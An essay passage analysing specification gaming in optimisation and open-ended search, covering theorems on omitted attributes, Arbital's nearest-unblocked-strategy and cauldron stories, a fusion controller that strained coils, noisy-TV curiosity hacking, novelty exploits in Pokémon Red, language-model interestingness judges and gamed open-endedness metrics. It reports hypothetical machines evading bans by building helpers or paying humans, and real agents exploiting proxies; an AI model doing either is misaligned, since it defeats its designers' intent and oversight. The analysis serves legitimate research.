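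In this example the value cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any utility level u, the possible states with at least that utility must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. In exactly these problems, any criterion that omits an attribute eventually drives utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The proof resembles the earlier one. Among all states with utility of at least u, one has the highest score, but taking a bit more from the omitted attribute still raises that score, so the top-scoring states must all have utility below u.

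The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, given some technical requirements on U and C. Diminishing returns in what the designer values therefore make omitting an attribute more harmful, because the search keeps increasing attributes that are already plentiful by reducing one that is becoming scarce.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption about the shared resource. If staying upright helps a simulated robot run faster, a search for speed will keep it upright without being told to. An attribute the criterion omits is at risk when giving up some of it allows more of what the criterion measures. This happened in Batra's humanoid search, where the humanoids in the corner of the grid without foot contact gave up standing upright.

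An archive can be diverse and still contain none of the omitted good. Suppose a quality-diversity search sorts the splits by the amount of the first good and keeps the highest-scoring split in each cell. The winner is (2, 5, 5, 0) in the cell for 2 units and (6, 3, 3, 0) in the cell for 6 units. The winners in the other cells also have none of the fourth good, so every split in the archive has a true value of zero. If the search sorts by the fourth good instead, the cell for amounts from 3 to 4 keeps (3, 3, 3, 3), the best split there is. So recording a neglected variable as a feature can be enough to keep the best split in the archive, even if the variable isn't added to the score. Someone still has to know which cell to look in, because the highest score is in the cell with the least of the fourth good.

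### Forbidding one bad solution

The natural response to an extreme outcome is to forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates what can happen next with a story about a machine whose goal is human happiness. It first tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin, and its programmers add a large penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that is not on any list. When the programmers penalise all forced drugging by the machine, it plans to build a separate system to do the drugging, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin.

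Each step has the same cause. Options close to the forbidden one usually share the properties that made it score high. A penalty lowers the scores only of options inside its boundary, so the new maximum tends to lie just outside. In the four-goods example, a rule against leaving exactly zero of the fourth good would lead the search to leave 0.01 of it, which gives a true value of about 0.6. If the rule instead sets a minimum, the search always leaves exactly that amount, so a minimum of 0.5 gives a true value of 28 and a minimum of 1 gives 49.

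These patches do get better, though, because each one limits the omitted variable itself, whereas the programmers in the story were listing instances. A forum post, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, illustrates the difference with a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colours. The post proposes that the robot should treat the patches as examples and learn the general rule not to break vases. A commenter points out that this works only if the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may fit the evidence more simply than any rule about vases.

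Another comment under the post describes an actual case involving Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that devised its own rules of thumb for exploring a subject. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own*, it easily won the 1981 tournament of Traveller, a game of fleet design, with a fleet built on principles it found itself, with some help from Lenat. The rules required each fleet to hold back a share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The rules explicitly permitted the swap, but players had only used it in desperation near the end of a stalemate. The directors then made the swap slower. In Lenat's words, the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One new loophole was for a damaged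 ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down.

This is Lenat's own account, and he does not say how many loopholes there were. In the drug story, each patch at least closes the loophole it was meant to close. Lenat's account adds that a new rule can also create new options.

A ban can work if the domain is small enough to check every alternative. In noughts and crosses, one can forbid the centre square and check that none of the other eight gives the same advantage. Chess is far too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep correcting what it counts as a good position. According to Arbital, we should expect bans to fail when the domain is rich and the designer has no exact definition of value. Open-ended exploration usually meets both conditions.

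In the comments on Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with most of this but doubts that it matters much in practice. He thinks reasonable people won't build a system that maximises an explicit quantity minus some ad hoc penalties, because the design looks so hopeless. He may be right about advanced general-purpose AI, but the objection is weaker for the searches discussed here, since the humanoid search, with its speed score and height rule, had more or less that design.

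### Why a modest target may not produce a modest solution

If maximising causes the problem, asking for less seems a natural remedy. Arbital tests this idea with a version of the sorcerer's apprentice in which a machine is told to fill a cauldron. Four buckets of water would be enough, but if the machine's score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. If its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water.

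Next the owner tries a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water no longer raises the score. But the machine can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full, so maximising the expected score now means maximising the probability that it does. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron might raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the extreme plan still wins.

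The owner could then accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Both the flood and the four buckets meet this standard, so some other part of the machine determines which plan is chosen. For example, if the component that proposes plans favours those that take less disk space, it might propose "keep pouring" instead of "add four buckets and shut down safely". A machine could also meet the standard by building a second machine that maximises the score. Arbital concludes that the problem is hard to fix with simple patches because an agent's reasoning has many stages, and the extreme solution can return if even one stage ranks options and prefers the top one.

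The example is hypothetical and the disk-space story is rather contrived, but the point about stages applies quite directly to archives. If the designer caps the score, the rule for replacing a cell's occupant stops favouring extreme candidates above the cap, but the generator may still produce them more often than others. A person who sorts the finished archive and breaks ties by another number, such as speed or length, selects for that number.

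### The fusion controller

A tokamak is a ring-shaped nuclear fusion device in which magnetic coils hold a very hot plasma away from the walls. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks in a simulator to command all 19 control coils of a research tokamak in Lausanne, then ran the networks on the real machine without further tuning. The reward measured how closely the plasma matched targets for properties such as position, current and shape. The researchers wanted this reward "minimally specified" to give the learning algorithm as much freedom as possible.

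Martin Riedmiller, one of the researchers, told the podcast TalkRL that an early controller used that freedom to hold the plasma stable for the full two seconds, which the Swiss physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. Human engineers would never have used the coils that way, but the DeepMind team hadn't known it was a bad idea. The physicists asked them not to do it again because they feared the machine would eventually break.

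Riedmiller describes the fix as a constraint, "Do not use the coils in that way." Dharna and colleagues report that the team removed the auxiliary coils from the actions available to the controller and retrained it. The new controller stabilised the plasma by other means. The ban worked, probably because the coils, like the moves in noughts and crosses, are few enough that the team could name the ones to leave alone. Neither account mentions penalising strain in the reward, and the ban would not cover a controller that found another way to strain the machine.

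The evidence for the strain is Riedmiller's recollection, without measurements, and the published paper doesn't mention the incident. But Degrave and colleagues do report a milder example of the same mechanism. When they rewarded a controller only for the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma less elongated. This removed a vertical instability, which made position and current easier to control. But elongated plasmas hold their heat better, and the reward had no term for heat or elongation.

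### When the optimum is not at an edge

Diminishing returns in the criterion keep a search from sacrificing one measured good for another. In the four-goods example, the search gives the three measured goods equal shares because the criterion is their product, which is small when any factor is small. If the criterion were instead a weighted sum, such as 1.1 times the first good plus the other three, the search would spend all 12 units on the first good, and the true value would be zero even though the criterion measures all four goods.

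Degrave and colleagues built this kind of balance into their reward. They converted the error on each objective into a quality between 0 and 1, and combined the qualities so that improving the worst one usually raised the reward most. A controller could gain little by perfecting the current while the shape drifted from its target. The strain on the coils wasn't among the objectives, so this balancing didn't limit it.

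Diminishing returns on the measured goods are not enough to protect an omitted good. As long as a little more of a measured good raises the score at all, the search will take it from the omitted one. Protecting the omitted good requires a cap on how much of each measured good counts. If each counts only up to 3 units, the score reaches its maximum with 9 units spent, and spending the other 3 on measured goods adds nothing. Any cap between 2 and 3.5 gives a true value of at least 48, provided that the rest of the budget goes to the fourth good. The criterion doesn't guarantee this, and if another stage of the search favors other uses, the leftover may go elsewhere.

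The more complete remedy, which Arbital calls full coverage, is to measure every variable that matters and weigh them as the designer would. The search then has no free variable to push to an extreme, and the maximum in the example is the equal split. It is a separate question whether anyone can write such a criterion for a search with no fixed end. The theorems on whether any workable criterion is safe bear on that question.

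Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can also reach the optimum with an incomplete criterion by changing it during the search. At each step, the criterion includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the search must leave all others unchanged. Starting from (1, 3, 3, 5), which has a true value of 45, the designer would include only the first and last goods in the criterion. The best split of their 6 units is 3 and 3, which raises the true value to the maximum of 81. In general, the process ends when all sensitivities are equal, and that state is optimal if U is concave and C is convex.

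The method requires the designer to know which attribute matters most at each step, including attributes that were too hard to put into the criterion at the start. It also requires the search to leave a large and perhaps unknown set of other attributes unchanged, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. If a search finds kinds of outcome that nobody had thought of, the designer may not have a list of attributes to choose from.

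## Do novelty, curiosity and interestingness escape the problem?

Besides rewarding exploits, a fixed score can steer a search away from the goal it measures. This led some researchers in evolutionary computation, a field in which programs breed and select candidate solutions, to drop goals from the search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out, even though that looks like a step backwards.

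A score is called deceptive if following it leads to a dead end. For example, a two-legged robot that earns points for distance may get better at falling forward instead of learning to walk, because its first clumsy steps would cover less ground. This differs from the failures described so far because the highest-scoring behavior can still be the intended one. When a maze robot earns points for ending near the exit, a robot at the exit does get the top score, but following the score can lead to a dead end before any robot gets there.

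### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards a candidate for differing from what the search has already produced. The designer describes each behaviour by a few numbers and defines a distance between behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier discoveries. Candidates with high novelty reproduce, and any candidate above a fixed threshold enters the archive, so similar behaviour scores lower the next time.

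In Lehman and Stanley's main experiment, small neural networks steered simulated robots through a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. The other used only each robot's finishing point, and scored it by the average squared distance to its k nearest neighbours. With k = 2, a robot that finished 3 and 5 units from its two nearest neighbours would score (9 + 25)/2 = 17, wherever the exit was.

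In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends lie close to the exit, and a robot has to move well away from the exit before reaching it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. The search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection succeeded in 4.

This is good evidence that novelty can lead a search to a target. It is weaker evidence about whether novelty is a good criterion for what to keep, because Lehman and Stanley had a separate test of success, finishing within five units of the exit, and open-ended exploration has no such test.

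They also found that novelty search does badly when two outer walls are removed, so that robots can leave the maze for the empty space around it. It succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for the direct score. In the closed maze, a robot has to learn to get around walls to reach a new place, but in the open one it can earn a reward by wandering off in a slightly different direction from earlier robots. These robots exploit the novelty score, because they score high without having learned anything about the maze.

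When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, performance hardly changed, even though the more detailed description made more behaviours count as different. They think this is because their search starts with very small networks and enlarges them gradually, and erratic paths usually require larger networks. Comparing robots only by distance from the exit did more harm, because robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as the same, and the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search therefore still depends on a designer's judgment about which differences matter.

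### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards apply a similar idea to a single agent that learns by trial and error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and the model's error is its reward. In the version tested by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the reward for taking action aₜ after seeing image xₜ is

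rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ turns an image into a list of features and f is the prediction of those features. The error tends to be high in places the agent has rarely visited. As the model learns a place, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal part of the goal, much as the height rule did for Batra's humanoid. The curious agents collected more points than agents that acted randomly in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, while losing brings back the familiar starting screen, so a curious agent tries to stay alive.

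They suggest that this works partly because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, the designers had already linked novelty to progress in the games, as the outer walls did in the maze. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than a random one.

Randomness can completely break the link between prediction error and useful learning. The standard example is a television that shows random images. Nobody can predict the next image, so the prediction error never falls, and an agent that maximises it will stay in front of the screen. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this as reward hacking, because watching teaches the agent nothing useful. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a 3D maze with a television that the agent could control.

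*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a small version of the problem in a world of 900 cells, each showing 200 black or white pixels. Half the cells are predictable. In the other half, a coin flip resets each pixel at every visit. A model that knows nothing can guess 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The experiment included two curiosity rewards that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, labelled V1 and V2. V1 is most likely the raw prediction error, and V2 its decrease over time. After 35,000 steps with V1, the average error on the predictable half was 7.11, so the model had learned practically nothing there. With V2 it was 2.94.

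Researchers have also tried keeping prediction error as the reward but changing what the agent predicts. One method trains φ to keep only what the agent's actions can affect, so it leaves out a television that changes by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails once the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the screen.

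In random network distillation, the model learns to predict what a fixed, randomly initialised network outputs for the current image, instead of predicting the future. The same image always produces the same output, so the error should eventually vanish. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried the television with it, and watching it still earned the highest rewards. The likely reason is that every random image is a new input whose output the model has not yet learned.

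*BAMDP Shaping* describes another option, rewarding the agent for changes in the error. The agent then gains reward when it turns to the television and loses reward when it looks away. Over a long run, these rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they can't distort another reward. For the same reason, they offer no lasting incentive to explore when there is no other reward, as in the experiments with curiosity alone.

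### Flowers in Pokémon Red

A less artificial case comes from Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player travels between towns, captures and trains creatures, and battles "gym leaders". An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything the game marks as important, so it learns very little if it is rewarded only for those achievements. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game and at first rewarded it for seeing new screens.

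Whidden's program kept an index of shrunken screenshots. At each step, if no stored screenshot was within a set threshold of the current screen, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the index. The index worked much like the archive in novelty search, applied to single moments of play.

At first the reward worked well, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water and flowers and walking characters together kept producing screens that were not in the index. Staying there earned novelty rewards much more easily than travelling to the next town.

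The game can't produce new images endlessly, as a random television can, but it doesn't need to. Six elements moving independently among four positions each would already give 4⁶ = 4,096 different screens.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This was an easy case, because anyone watching could see why the agent stayed there, and the animations presumably changed the picture less than a new place did. If an important change, such as a new line of dialogue, altered fewer pixels than the flowers, no threshold could reward the change without also rewarding the flowers.

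Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap needed a reward for novelty, random animations, and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present, and not their exact shape, would have avoided it. But they warn that a richer representation may just move the problem to a higher level. For instance, an agent given a list of the items it carried might earn rewards by putting them in new orders. They expect it to be harder to work out which feature is attracting the agent when tasks are more complex.

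### Learning progress and compression progress

Learning progress rewards a fall in error, so the television gives no reward, because the error on pure noise never falls. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses learning progress to choose training tasks. It keeps a running average of the agent's success rate on each task, and a second average that follows the first more slowly. A large gap between the two means that performance has recently changed, so the agent gets more practice on that task. Because the gap counts in both directions, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

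An agent's performance doesn't change on tasks that are impossible or already mastered, so it rarely practices them. But small variations on familiar tasks can still offer some progress. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations forever, because each arrangement can be learned and there is always another.

The optimizer's curse also applies to measured progress. A success rate of 50% estimated from 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so among thousands of tasks, some will seem to show a lot of progress even though their true success rates aren't changing.

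Schmidhuber's later proposal, compression progress, doesn't depend on a list of tasks. The system stores its experience as a model plus whatever the model fails to predict, and counts the bits needed for both. A new observation is interesting to the extent that it helps shorten the total. Noise is uninteresting by this measure because no model can compress it.

This criterion can still favour structure that nobody cares about. For example, a short program can generate a million-bit file from a secret number. The file looks random until the system finds the program and the number, which let it compress the file to perhaps a thousand bits. There are many such files, and a useful scientific discovery might save far fewer bits than compressing one of them.

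Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, distinguish such cases. An object may contain regularities of its own, which allow only "local" progress, or it may reveal structure in what the system already knows. They regard the second as interesting in context. But their measure is the expected shortening of the old data and the new object together, so a bit saved inside a pointless file counts as much as any other.

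A reward for complexity itself is open to a related failure, causal Goodhart. People produce much of today's complexity, so it tends to accompany things they value. A powerful system that manufactured complexity directly would not have to preserve any of those things.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber are mainly concerned with timing. Most of these measures can show how much a system has learned only after it has done the work, but an explorer must decide beforehand where to spend its effort. In an idealised setting, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple kinds of computing system support this result. A search that strictly favoured objects with recent breakthroughs would abandon those whose structure emerges only after long work, even though the rule seems sensible on average. This is close to the problem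 that led Lehman and Stanley to give up objectives.

### Asking a language model

Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for novelty, diversity or interestingness often lead to pathological results when a search optimises them. They think that specifying by hand what makes a challenge interesting "is unlikely to yield satisfactory results". They propose asking a language model instead, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring. Their method, OMNI, works as follows when there is a fixed list of tasks:

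1. Give each task a weight according to its learning progress.
2. Tell the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which others people would find interesting to learn next. The prompt includes a few examples of such choices.
3. Multiply the weight of every task the model considers boring by 0.001.
4. Convert the weights into probabilities and draw the next training tasks.

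The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. It mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and GPT-4 as the judge. The third used AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached about 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

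| Tasks learned | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

If all 105 learnable tasks in Crafter showed equal progress, the 90 boring ones would take up 86% of training time without the filter and 0.6% with it. But the penalty is fixed, so if there were 15,000 boring tasks, they would take up half the training time even with the filter.

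The filter did almost as well as an oracle that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison, so the language models could recognise the kinds of triviality the researchers had chosen. In Crafter, these also included combined tasks and the same task under another name. The comparison doesn't show that the models could judge something truly new. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the other two methods drew their tasks at random, and most of those tasks were too difficult.

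None of these experiments put much optimization pressure on the judge, since nobody had trained a generator to produce tasks the judge would rate as interesting. Citing Goodhart's law, Zhang and colleagues predict that if somebody did, the judge might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting. They suggest updating it with further human ratings as often as necessary.

A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks together with the code for their environments. The generator can't take in the whole archive at once, so a second model compares each finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. This should catch many near-copies, but it won't catch mistakes that both models make about what is interesting.

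*Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) uses a language model to choose interesting inputs for simple prediction rules. To predict whether a room is occupied, the method chooses humidity over carbon dioxide, which is a more accurate but unsurprising predictor. On another dataset, it found that papers with a colon in the title are more likely to be cited.

Sato accepts lower accuracy in exchange for interest, but a large search for surprising rules would also collect more false ones. Suppose half of unsurprising candidate rules are true but only one in fifty surprising ones is, and a statistical test passes 80% of true rules and 5% of false ones. Then 94% of the unsurprising rules that pass are true, compared with 25% of the surprising ones.

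### How well the model's taste matches people's

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt how far it will generalise. They argue that what a person would learn from next may differ from what an artificial system would, and that language models have no special access to information about what they themselves could still learn. This objection matters a great deal if the goal is a system that keeps improving itself. It matters less if the goal is to find things that people value, because the test is then whether the model's judgments agree with people's.

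Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this on mathematics. Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, records which theorems its contributors list as main results, which appear on curated lists, and which have names. A language model rated theorems from their statements alone. In pairs from the same field where people had singled out only one theorem, the model rated that theorem higher 76% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of record. A simple formula fitted to measurable features, such as the length of the proof and the depth of the results it rests on, scored 78% to 83%. Combining the two gave 81% to 87%, so each contributed information the other lacked.

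Close variants were much harder. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions, such as special cases and weakened forms, of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. The fitted formula reached 62%, but mostly by using the text before the theorem in its file, which authors write with the theorem in mind.

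This weakness matters for a search that improves candidates through small changes, because it mostly chooses between close variants. But it isn't evidence of an exploit, since no search was optimising against the judge. Zhang and colleagues' warning isn't evidence of one either, because it is a prediction. The model that Rentschler and Roberts trained to get a "Yes" shows that a search can exploit a language model's verdict, but that verdict was about correctness. The judges in Gangloff's study were models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

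The judge did worst on definitions. It was right 55% of the time when telling the library's main definitions from the others, where chance is 50%. The amount of later use was a better guide, at 68%. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible, which is hard to see in advance. He suggests that an automated explorer could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. In Mathlib, though, people decide which theorems to add. An automated explorer would generate the uses itself, so it could keep a pointless definition because equally pointless theorems use it.

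## Can open-endedness itself be measured without trivial winners?

The criteria discussed so far rate single outcomes, such as a gait, a task or a theorem. Researchers in artificial life, who build computer models of evolving organisms, also need a criterion for whether a whole system keeps producing new things, as life on Earth has. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) traces the field to disappointment with models such as Tierra, which produced complex and varied programs early on and then nothing significantly new.

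A trivial winner passes a test of open-endedness without doing anything the test's designers would call inventive. The simplest example is a program that counts. Suppose a system is open-ended if it will always eventually exceed its current complexity. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) shows that a program that writes out all strings in order passes this test if complexity means the length of a string's shortest description. Only finitely many strings have descriptions below any given length, so a program that never repeats itself must eventually exceed that length. The counting program fails a stricter definition that forbids large drops in complexity, because it eventually reaches numbers that are very easy to describe, such as a 1 followed by a million zeros.

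### Counting what evolution keeps using

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, measured how much organisms use their new genes. They wanted a measure that change alone would not satisfy, since a turbulent fluid changes constantly without evolving, and useless DNA can pile up over generations. In their model, simulated bugs search a grid for food, and each of a bug's 1,024 genes pairs a pattern of nearby food with a move.

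1. Every gene has a counter, which goes up by one each time the bug acts on that gene.
2. Offspring inherit the counters along with the genes, but a mutation resets the counter of the gene it changes.
3. The researcher picks a usage level u₀ that useless genes seldom reach. Moving costs food, so bugs that keep making bad moves tend to die out.
4. If P(t, u) is the share of genes at time t with a count of at least u, evolutionary activity is A(t) = −∂P/∂u at u = u₀.

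A(t) is high when many genes are crossing u₀, so it measures how fast the population acquires genes that prove useful. Bedau and Packard proposed using it in a test for life, comparable to Turing's test in artificial intelligence. They also warned of false positives. For example, if a researcher attached the counters to single DNA letters, changes in nonfunctional DNA could register as activity.

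Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, simplified the count to age. A component, such as a genotype or a family of species, earns one point for every time step it exists. A system has unbounded activity if the number of components keeps growing, new ones keep lasting long enough to look useful, and the average activity per component stays bounded. To judge usefulness in a model, they ran a "neutral shadow" with the same timing of births and deaths, but chose at random which creatures reproduce or die. The fossil record met the criteria for unbounded activity, and Echo, a model in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not. The test was easier for the fossil record, though. It has no shadow, so Bedau and colleagues took a family's mere presence in it as good evidence of usefulness.

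A few years later an artificial system passed the test. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* applied the statistics to Geb, a world of at most 400 organisms controlled by neural networks. In a typical run of six million steps, the number of components stayed bounded but their average activity kept rising. This also counts as unbounded, because total activity then grows without limit.

Channon then looked for faults in the test. If the number of components is bounded, keeping a single one forever makes the average grow without limit. Among 50 components, one that has survived for six million steps adds 120,000 to the average even if the other 49 are new. The median avoids this problem, but it rose in the shadow as well as in Geb, and it appeared bounded relative to the shadow. Channon trusted neither result, because after a long run the shadow population differs too much from the real one for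 a fair comparison. A revised test in 2002 again classified Geb as unbounded.

*Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2005) describes attempts to get an obviously unlifelike system classified as unbounded, all of which failed. That counts in favour of the statistics, but systems chosen by a few researchers test them much less severely than a search would.

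### Hintze's walkers

In 2019 Hintze presented a very simple system and claimed that it met all the published requirements for open-ended evolution. In Taylor's description, agents start at the centre of a grid and follow a path written in their genome as a sequence of "right", "left" and "forward". Each square gives points to every agent that crosses it, but the more agents cross it, the fewer points each receives. If a square is worth one point, split equally, an agent alone on ten squares earns 10 points, while five agents on the same ten squares earn 2 each. Selection therefore favours paths that few other agents take.

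Hintze measured complexity as the size in bytes of a genome after compression with Zlib. For diversity, he took one random genome from each run and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another, averaged over all pairs. Both measures grew exponentially, even though the agents still did nothing but walk. Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity more than it needs "open-endedness for the sake of open-endedness".

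The measures are easy to satisfy. A choice among three symbols carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so compressed size can keep growing only if the genomes get longer. Random sequences are the hardest to compress, so they get the highest complexity for their length. Two long random sequences also differ by an amount roughly proportional to their length. A program that kept doubling its genomes by adding random symbols would therefore show exponential growth in both measures without selection.

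Taylor replies in a footnote that Hintze misread some of the requirements, but doesn't say which. One may be from Taylor's own list, *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015), which calls for a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and of interactions. On that reading, Hintze's world fails because it has endless different paths but only one kind of interaction, sharing a square.

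Taylor's main objection is that the model explores a fixed space and can't open a new one. A gene for "left" always means "left", and the world has no physics that could give a sequence of moves a new effect. The rules for building, scoring and copying agents are fixed too. Only the crowd changes, which affects the reward for each square. Taylor calls this exploratory open-endedness, in contrast to systems that reach "door-opening" states from which a larger space becomes available.

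Hintze's example shows that growth in compressed size and edit distance is poor evidence of invention. It is weaker evidence against the published requirements, because that case depends on how one reads them. Taylor gives a good reason to exclude the model, and he had published the framework behind it in the same journal issue as Hintze's paper, so he didn't make it up afterwards. But applying it requires someone to inspect a system's design and decide what would count as a new space, so it doesn't supply a number that could replace Hintze's measures. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that the field keeps having to refine its requirements after new evidence.

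The walkers are also a different kind of exploit from the hip-gliding humanoid. Hintze knew both the requirements and what researchers hoped for, and deliberately built a system that met only the requirements. This proves that such systems exist, but it is little evidence of how often a search would find one. The model's simplicity should still worry a designer, because if a system with three symbols and one scoring rule can pass, a search through possible systems would probably find similar ones early.

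### Selection by an arbitrary number

*Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (Sayama, 2018) scores fitness in an evolutionary simulation with a hash function, so the scores have no meaning. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks arbitrary but is always the same for that input. In the paper's model, Hash Chemistry, particles of 1,000 types drift around a square and occasionally change type. The program repeatedly picks a random group of neighbouring particles and hashes the list of their types to get a fitness f between 0 and 1. It deletes the group with probability 1 − f and copies it with probability f, or less where particles are crowded.

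Sayama wanted a space of possibilities that evolution can't exhaust. All 1,000 single types appeared early in the runs, but the number of different groups that had copied themselves kept growing almost linearly over 2,000 steps. The average size of a copied group also rose, from just over three particles at step 100 to about 4.3 at the end.

The count of new kinds of group would be misleading by itself, as a control experiment shows. Sayama replaced the hash function with fresh random numbers, so that nothing could adapt, and raised their average to keep the population alive. This control produced about three times as many new kinds of group as the version with selection. Group size distinguished the two versions because it levelled off in the control.

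It is unclear whether group size would keep growing. Sayama fitted one curve that rises forever and another that levels off at 5.9 particles. They explain 99.975% and 99.974% of the variation in average size, respectively, and differ by 0.04 particles at step 2,000. At step one million they would predict 6.3 and 5.0 particles, but the original experiments already took a month of computing. Sayama also acknowledges that the limit on crowding makes the set of possible groups finite.

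A newer version of the model produced a trivial winner that nobody designed. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) describe patches of connected cells that compete on a grid. The program draws two occupied cells at random, and the patch with the higher hash score copies itself over the other. On grids up to 300 cells wide, patches stayed at two or three cells on average, though new patterns kept appearing on a grid 200 cells wide. On grids 320 or more cells wide, at least half of the runs ended with a giant patch that filled about 65% of the space.

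The largest patches won because of their size, not their scores. They contain more cells, so the program draws them more often. A patch with 90% of the occupied cells will be drawn against itself in 81% of contests, and it then copies itself whatever its score. Across the runs on these larger grids, average score tended to fall as average size rose. Anyone who used patch size to measure complexity would rate these runs the most successful, even though a single structure had taken over. Horiguchi and Sayama describe size as a deliberately simple proxy, and they had only ten runs for each grid width. Still, this case is closer to an ordinary exploit than Hintze's, because selection within the model produced it.

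### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, papers or game strategies. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts artifact T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

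- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead one looks, something less predictable lies further on.
- *Learnability*: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes an artifact easier to predict.

E stands for the average over chance. Hughes and colleagues check the definition against the noisy television that traps curious agents. Novelty fails because once an observer has learned the overall distribution of the noise, every future image is equally unpredictable. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the observer may keep being surprised, but learnability fails because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

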